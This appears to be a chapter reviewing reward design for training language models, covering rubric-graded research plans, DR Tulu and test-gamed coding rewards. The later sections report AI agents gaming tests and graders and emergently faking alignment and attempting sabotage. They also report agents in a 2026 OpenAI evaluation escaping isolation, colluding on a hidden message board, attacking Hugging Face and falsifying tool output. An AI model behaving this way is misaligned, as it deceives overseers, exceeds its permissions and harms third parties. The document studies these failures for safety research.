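2. For each insight, it writes a research goal, 15 rubric criteria and a reference solution. The goal describes the problem the paper's authors faced without giving away their answer, and the reference solution summarises what they did.
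3. Claude-4-Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, reduces each rubric to ten criteria and scores the results. The best-scoring goal from each paper goes into the dataset.

This gave 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers. The researchers built separate datasets from medical papers and from recent preprints in eight subjects.

The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sees only the goal. The grader is a frozen copy of the same model from before training, and it also sees the rubric and the reference solution. Checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one, so a model can give useful rewards to a copy of itself. The grader first lists the plan's weaknesses, because models of this size were otherwise too lenient. It then checks the part of the plan that addresses each criterion against seven general guidelines, which cover matters such as specific detail, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost.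 A criterion counts as satisfied only if that part violates none of them. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\text{criteria satisfied}}{\text{criteria in the rubric}} - P$$

where *P* is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the required tags, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies seven of ten criteria earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it runs to 760 words. Without the limit, plans grew much longer in early experiments.

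Training used GRPO with eight plans per goal and no KL penalty. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter policy, Claude-4-Sonnet judged that the plans satisfied 12.0% of criteria before training, 23.3% after training with the KL penalty and 29.7% after training without it. Grading with only the general guidelines gave 20.9%, and with only the specific criteria 19.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions reduced the score to 3.4%. The model learned their style but missed even requirements stated in the goal.

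### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal and had 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. After catching an annotator using a language model in the pilot, the researchers hid instructions in the task in white text to expose anyone who pasted it into a model.

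The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons (±5.3 points). The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Question | Trained model's plan preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1 |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4 |
| Which is more sound? | 72.5 |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7 |
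| Which is more feasible? | 36.4 |

All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and they preferred the trained model on 31 of these. If every expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model regardless of the goal, all three would prefer it on about 34 goals and the other model on about 3. The verdicts therefore support the claim that training improved the plans on average, but they are weak evidence about any particular plan.

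The low scores for clarity and feasibility suggest that training made the plans more thorough partly by making them more complicated. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which was poor at judging cost and effort.

### Self-graded gains and stronger judges

The grader's scores rose throughout training, but the scores Claude-4-Sonnet gave using the same rubrics stopped improving at about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the grader may have wrongly rewarded. On cost and effort, the grader's scores rose while Claude's fell. The researchers therefore used the checkpoint from step 100 for the expert study.

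Up to that point, some of the gain carried over. GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet gave the trained models higher rubric scores on the subjects they were trained on. These judges also compared pairs of plans without the rubric, using instructions similar to the experts'. The last three columns show how often each judge preferred the trained model's plan.

| Goals | Rubric score, average of three judges (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini (%) | Claude (%) |
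|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25.6 → 31.4 | 62.2 | 80.0 | 51.8 |
| Preprints | 27.3 → 30.6 | 55.9 | 64.8 | 29.3 |
| Medicine | 39.6 → 45.0 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 28.5 |

Claude scored the trained models higher in all three fields when it had the rubric, but without the rubric it chose the untrained model's plans on more than 70% of preprint and medical goals. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal with medical answers.

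It is unclear how much weight Claude's preference deserves. On the 100 goals from the expert study, Claude agreed with the experts' majority half the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08. GPT-5 agreed 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. This suggests GPT-5's judgements are more reliable on the machine learning plans, but no experts compared the medical or preprint plans.

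Absolute rubric scores also depend heavily on the grader. The experts judged that the untrained model's plans satisfied 73.8% of criteria and the trained model's plans 79.8%. The language-model graders gave much lower scores, but both groups found an improvement of about six points.

### A full score for an unsound plan

One goal in the paper is to design an automated system that improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools more reliably. In an invented plan for this goal, a language model writes 50 varied practice queries for each tool, calls the tool, and rewrites the documentation after every failure. It stops when two consecutive versions are nearly identical, and starts again when the tool changes. For the final test, three language models answer the same 50 queries with the old and the new documentation.

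The test is worthless because the system has already rewritten the documentation around those queries. If the new version contains their solutions, success could rise from 60% to 95% on the practice queries and stay at 60% on new ones. The plan can still earn marks on the criteria most closely related to this flaw:

| Criterion, shortened | What earns the mark | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
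| Prevents overfitting by stopping when consecutive versions indicate it | stops when two versions are nearly identical | documentation that contains all the solutions also stops changing |
| Explores a diverse range of uses | writes 50 varied queries | the final test contains no new queries |
| Works with different language models | tests three models | all three can copy the solutions |

None of the ten criteria requires a test on new queries. The guideline on overlooked flaws covers only flaws that invalidate the criterion being checked, so a strict grader might deduct a mark or two from the unsound plan, while a more literal one would give it 10 out of 10. A better plan that reserves new queries for the test but doesn't account for changes to the tools would score 9 out of 10. With the literal grader, GRPO would favour the unsound plan. As with the medical rubrics, even a perfectly accurate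 verifier could not supply the missing criterion.

Half of the ten criteria also restate requirements from the goal, such as full automation, so the policy can address them by repeating the prompt in more detail. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) criticises rubrics that a policy can satisfy by paraphrasing the question. Its questions come from a paper's aims and background, and its criteria come from the paper's method and experiments. It reports that 3.7% of its criteria leak into the question, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets. The lower leakage makes paraphrase less useful, but the criteria can still miss a requirement that the paper's authors took for granted and left out of the methods section.

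### Rewriting the rubric during training: DR Tulu

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) revised their rubrics throughout training. Their agent searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long report with citations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 examples generated with GPT-5, then trained it with a variant of GRPO on about 9,000 questions. The rubric reward scores the final report, whereas TRACE gives separate credit to each tool call.

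Each question has some permanent criteria. For most questions, GPT-4.1 writes these before training from the results of a web search. Others are added at every training step:

1. The policy writes several reports on the question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the search results behind them and the current rubric. It adds positive criteria for strengths or newly found facts, and negative criteria for faults.
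3. GPT-4.1-mini marks every report on each criterion with 0, 0.5 or 1, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. The system deletes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number from the top.

The score uses the same formula as the medical rubrics, except that only positive weights count in the denominator. Suppose two positive criteria have weights of 3 and 2, and copying text from a source has a weight of −1. A report that fully meets both criteria but copies text scores (3 + 2 − 1)/5 = 0.8.

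Deleting a criterion that every report meets doesn't change the reports' GRPO advantages, but it removes a safeguard. For example, if no report copies text, the criterion against copying is deleted, and GPT-4.1 has to detect the problem again if copying returns.

Ranking criteria by standard deviation also favours common differences over serious ones. A criterion that four of eight reports meet has a standard deviation of 0.5. One that only one of the eight reports fails, because of a dangerous error, has a standard deviation of 0.33, so it is more likely to be dropped when the list is full.

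Shao and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an experiment on a single question, which asked for a survey of a research field. The policy sometimes answered with Python code. New negative criteria penalised this, and code became rarer than in a run with a fixed rubric. But the fixed rubric's only criterion was to mention the field's first paper, so the comparison was weak.

The main results come from four benchmarks that grade long reports, largely with rubrics. SQAv2 tests reviews of scientific literature and also scores citations.

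| Agent | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

Much of DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi comes from citations, which Tongyi does not produce. Without SQAv2, the lead shrinks from 15.6 to 6.8 points, and DR Tulu falls 2 points behind OpenAI's agent. Two of the OpenAI scores come from samples of only 100 questions.

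Rewriting the rubrics probably accounts for less than half of the 11.7-point gain from reinforcement learning. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial search-based criteria, average performance on three of the benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, though the gap widened during training.

Basing criteria on search results made a similar difference in a shorter comparison of fixed rubrics. After 500 steps, the average score was 56.7 with criteria based on search results, 55.6 with criteria written from the model's memory, and 54.8 with one general rubric for every question, compared with 54.7 for the starting model. Criteria based on search more often required specific facts (56% compared with 22%), which makes it harder to earn credit by vaguely mentioning a topic.

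The method also works with a weaker model. When Qwen3-8B wrote and marked the criteria, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT models did this.

The runs with the highest training reward did not always do best on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that this happened because the training rubrics differed from the test rubrics and because the agents hacked the training judge. A changing rubric also makes the reward curve hard to interpret, because a score of 0.6 late in training is based on different criteria from a score of 0.6 at the start.

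### A controlled test of changing rubrics

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested whether new criteria add anything to good human-written ones. In their example, the rubric for a question about how to detect carbon dioxide rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks, and a useful remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide earns nothing extra.

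The method compares a response from the current policy with one from a control policy, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini turns the differences into weighted criteria. Eight comparisons produce about eight new criteria after duplicates are removed, and these are added to the human-written rubric for that update.

The researchers justify this with a bound on the error in the policy gradient. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits some of them, then

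$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{missing}} |w_j|$$

If the missing criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, adding the one with weight 5 halves the bound. This assumes the new criterion belongs to the true reward and has the right weight. An irrelevant criterion could increase the error.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO and evaluated on AlpacaEval and on separate prompts with fixed, human-written rubrics. One comparison method also adds new criteria, but it uses o3-mini to derive them from single responses by the starting model.

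| Training rubric | General prompts (%) | Expert science prompts (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Win rate adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| plus comparisons with the starting model | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| plus comparisons with the previous policy | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

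On the human-written rubrics, most of the extra gain comes from having more criteria. Criteria from single responses added 1.9 and 1.7 points, and the best pairwise versions added another 0.3 and 0.6. The pairwise comparisons helped more on AlpacaEval, but the 8.6-point gain in win rate over human-written rubrics falls to 2.4 points when adjusted for length. Training on the human-written rubrics alone raised the raw win rate by 16.4 points but left the adjusted rate almost unchanged. Much of that improvement therefore came with longer answers. The tables have no error bars. Changing the rubric seems to help, but by less than the headline figure of up to 8 points suggests.

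The policy's outputs can also reveal faults that the reward doesn't penalize. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a writing run in which an agent that redesigns the reward during training found responses with word-count tags and leftover template text, several of which had received high rewards. The agent then added a penalty for such tags and text.

### Plans compared with outcomes

None of these rubrics measures whether a proposed study works. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after execution. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes in the average scores:

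| Review score | Language model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before execution, reviewers expected the language model's ideas to be more effective than the other ideas, scoring them 6.00 and 4.83 respectively. After execution, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewers had therefore overrated mainly the language model's ideas.

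This weakens the evidence from the 73.4% preference that Goel's experts expressed when predicting research outcomes, because they too judged plans on paper, and Goel and colleagues did not carry out any of the plans. It does not overturn the result, since both plans in each pair came from language models and might have fallen equally short in practice.

A high rubric score means that a plan addresses requirements drawn from a finished paper in enough detail to satisfy the grader. This is useful to a scientist who will check the plan before using it, particularly because experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. The score is much weaker evidence that the experiments would succeed. The reference solutions, which summarise studies that researchers had completed, satisfied only 24.1% of the criteria, while untested plans from the trained 4-billion-parameter model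 satisfied 29.7%. Llama-4-Maverick had left important details out of the summaries, so the score partly measures how much detail a plan includes.

Some later work tries to use experimental results in training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a model to predict which of two ideas will do better. Early runs with reinforcement learning alone led to reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so the researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of complete reasoning. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a policy to propose experiments for improving language models. The reward is based on a frozen model's prediction of each proposal's gain. The frozen model has access to records of real experiments, but the policy can still exploit its overestimates.

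## Coding agents rewarded by tests they can game

A computer can run a program in seconds, so developers usually reward coding agents for passing a set of tests, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1. Flattery, which was the problem with the GPT-4o update, can't improve a test result, and the same program gets the same result every time. But the reward can still be misspecified, because a program can pass the tests without solving the task.

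### Passing the tests and solving the task

Suppose a policy has to write a function that says whether a year is a leap year. The reward is 1 if the function gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and 0 otherwise. Here are four possible programs:

| Program | Tests passed | Years right, 2001 to 2400 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the full calendar rule | 3 of 3 | 400 of 400 | 1 |
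| Says yes whenever the year divides by 4 | 3 of 3 | 397 of 400 | 1 |
| Says yes only for 2024 | 3 of 3 | 304 of 400 | 1 |
| Applies the full rule, with a slip that affects only 2025 | 2 of 3 | 399 of 400 | 0 |

The program that recognises only 2024 is a hack, since it handles only the tested inputs. If these four programs form a GRPO group, the hack gets an advantage of +0.58, the same as the correct program, while the nearly perfect program with the slip gets −1.73.

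Adding tests for 1900 and 2000 would catch both the hack and the program that only divides by 4. But extra tests help only if the agent has to write better code to pass them. Coding agents often work in the same computer environment as the tests, where they may be able to find the expected answers or interfere with the checking. An agent that controls the checking can pass any number of tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls these behaviors environment-level exploitation and treats them as a separate class from padding an answer or exploiting a judge's blind spots.

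*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) presents a small environment for measuring how often models game their tests. The model can either solve a mathematical problem or manipulate the program that tests its solution. The proxy reward is for passing the test, and the true reward is for being mathematically correct. If 90 of 100 rollouts pass and only 60 are correct, at least 30 must have gamed the test.

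The experiments showed that a model can learn reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often fine-tune a model on solutions written by another model. When as little as 1% of these solutions contained reward hacking, the model learned it, and the behaviour returned during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an exploit that the model tries, and a few examples are enough to make it try. This fits the rubric experiments with a planted bias, in which hacking took hold sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers.

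### Hacking that spreads to other behaviour

A model that games tests writes bad code, but the larger worry is that it will also behave worse elsewhere. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds. The best-known demonstration for test gaming is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The researchers told a pre-trained model about possible exploits, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. The model learned to hack these environments, and it also began to feign agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent.

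Ordinary safety training on chat prompts restored good behaviour in chats but not in agentic tasks. Three other remedies worked: preventing the hacks, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the shortcut was acceptable (inoculation prompting). The usual explanation for inoculation prompting is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to break rules in general, but a model that has permission to take the shortcut isn't breaking a rule.

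The design was partly artificial because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits instead of waiting for it to discover them, and they chose environments that it could exploit. The study is therefore much better evidence about what happens once a model has learned to hack than about how often ordinary training teaches models to hack.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated the effect in a simple open-source environment, with four or five training runs per condition. When models were told about the exploits in the prompt, learning to hack increased misalignment on the researchers' tests. Inoculation prompting and training in environments made robust against the exploits each reduced the increase.

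The researchers also tried to build the permission into the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. Developers could do this once instead of adding a prompt to every environment. Behavioural tests suggested the model had taken up the intended belief, but hacking still increased misalignment. The document training even raised misalignment before reinforcement learning started, mainly on a test of whether the model would disrupt a monitor. Adding an inoculation prompt still helped these models. A belief that shows up in tests may have little influence on what a model learns from its rewards.

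Inoculation also doesn't stop the policy from learning to game the tests. Users still get code that handles only the tested inputs, even if the model behaves better in other ways. Making the environment robust would prevent both the gaming and the other bad behavior, but someone has to find its flaws first.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model trained with prompts that permit shortcuts might learn to misbehave only when a later prompt resembles them. Evaluations with ordinary prompts would then miss the misbehavior. At least, developers should repeat their evaluations with prompts similar to those used in training.

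### Observed and hidden reward in a grid

Production coding environments are too large and private for outsiders to study how a hack develops. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used much smaller tasks, a set of grid puzzles from 2017 called AI Safety Gridworlds. A language model sees the grid as text and chooses a move. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters with GRPO on four of the puzzles. Two of these have an observed reward, on which the model trains, and a hidden reward for what the designers wanted:

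- In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a circuit. The observed reward pays for entering certain tiles, marked with arrows, in the right direction. The hidden reward measures progress around the circuit.
- In Absent Supervisor, the short way to the goal crosses a penalised tile. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always includes it.

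The table gives approximate rewards after training. The last row is for a much larger model that had no training on the puzzles and completed laps as intended.

| Puzzle and model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B and 14B | 22 | 0 |
| Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24 | 48 |

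In Boat Race, models of every size learned to step onto one arrow tile and back again until time ran out. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both rewards, with no comparable gap between the two scores. Training therefore produced the gap, though the untrained models could barely play and so had little chance to show one.

Çağatan and Zhao see this as a failure of exploration. The models are competent enough to find a rewarding habit at once, GRPO reinforces it, and they never come across the better policy. The researchers tried four ways to fix this:

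- GiGPO, with its finer credit assignment, led to the same behaviour as GRPO in Absent Supervisor.
- A prompt that encouraged the model to look beyond the obvious move delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A bonus for randomness in the model's choices had no effect on the exploits when small. When it was ten times larger, the model's output became incoherent.

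Their explanation seems doubtful for Boat Race, because the large model that completed its laps earned an observed reward of 24, against 22 for stepping back and forth. To see how the rewards can be so close, suppose that each arrow gives 3 points, each move loses 1, and four of the circuit's eight tiles have arrows. A lap then earns 12 − 8 = 4 points in eight moves, and stepping onto an arrow tile and back earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two moves. Both earn half a point per move. An agent that had explored everything would have no reason to prefer laps, and crediting each move separately would only show that stepping back and forth earns just as much.

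Much the same is true of Absent Supervisor. The 14-billion-parameter model's observed reward of about 40 is roughly the maximum by the researchers' own estimate, so more exploration could hardly have raised it. The remaining gap came from the hidden penalty for taking the shorter route while the supervisor was absent, and that route earns more observed reward. The paper reports that the gap narrowed at 14 billion parameters, but in its rounded figures the gap is 15 points at both 7 and 14 billion. The 14-billion-parameter runs on these two puzzles also stopped before they had fully converged.

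Poor exploration better explains the failures in Island Navigation, where the observed reward is correct. The smaller models headed for the water, which ends the game and avoids the penalty for further moves, so they missed the larger reward for reaching the goal. One run of the largest model found the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum. Better exploration would improve behaviour here because the reward already favours good behaviour, but when the reward favours the exploit, fixing the behaviour requires changing the reward.

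The puzzle prompts also did not state the goal, unlike those for most coding tasks. When the researchers told the untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. Some of the apparent hacking in their tests of untrained models may therefore be due to the missing goal.

Even the hidden reward can be misleading. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored excellently on the hidden reward because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

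### What the agents wanted from the scorer

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says the intrusion compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Some safeguards were deliberately off. Because this happened during testing, the agents' actions earned no training reward, but the incident is relevant here because of how the agents treated the evaluation's score.

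In the ExploitGym evaluation, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. To prove that it succeeded, the agent must retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The flag is another proxy, because an agent might obtain it without exploiting the flaw.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

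Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the intended flaw. They did not think this was enough, because they had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They then spent much of their effort making false solutions look genuine or learning how the scorer worked. According to the review, this was also the main reason they attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other runs.

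OpenAI's configuration had no such check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive a scorer they had imagined.

The review's account of the agents' motive fits the evidence better than OpenAI's simpler one, which is that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Some agents may have been doing that, but an agent that can already produce the flag has little use for solutions, while information about the scorer would help it avoid disqualification.

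Adding a second judge to inspect how the agent passed may not fix a gameable test, because just expecting such a judge led agents to work on falsifying the evidence. Around 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool output, although every case the reviewers found was a small trial. The reviewers saw no agent succeed in rewriting its earlier record, but they could not rule it out.

Faulty tasks made this more likely. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent given an impossible task can only fail or cheat. Such tasks would be worse in training, because GRPO would strongly reinforce a single successful cheat among failed honest attempts.

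### The role of training rewards

OpenAI found that the models involved had been rewarded for cheating during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the hidden original, copied it, and received a positive reward, which OpenAI says reinforced the behaviour.

The company then searched the models' written reasoning from past training for similar cases. The models had cheated in this way increasingly often over the training runs that contributed to the incident, though mostly by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. They also probed the surrounding computer systems more often over one of these runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious cases rose sharply.

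So training rewarded some behaviour like that in the attack, and such behaviour became more common as training went on. The rewards plausibly contributed, but it is unclear how much, because a model also becomes more capable during training, and a more capable model would find more exploits even if none had been rewarded. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model in environments that don't reward the cheats, much as *Shallow Beliefs* did on a small scale.

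The models' behavior also depended on how they were run. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt.

The outside review can't settle the question because its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The reviewers could not run the internal model, and OpenAI removed some details of its training from their report to protect trade secrets. They also had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors in the agents' analysis and say they can't rule out deliberate deception, though they noticed none.

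METR has called for wider investigations in which outside experts can run the models concerned and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which large companies' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results.

OpenAI plans to add reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, and to set thresholds at which it will intervene in a training run. The thresholds could help even if nobody establishes the exact cause of the behaviour. The reward models are also proxies, so a policy may learn to hide the behaviour from them instead of stopping it.

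### What cheating does to measured ability

Cheating also makes it hard to say how capable a model is. METR (2026) ran into this in June, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

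| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This can underrate a model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval becomes very wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can change how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different results from the same model.

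ExploitGym's scores may have a similar problem. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks, but only 198 have never had an answer scored as correct. If the estimate is right, models have been credited with solving at least 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution.
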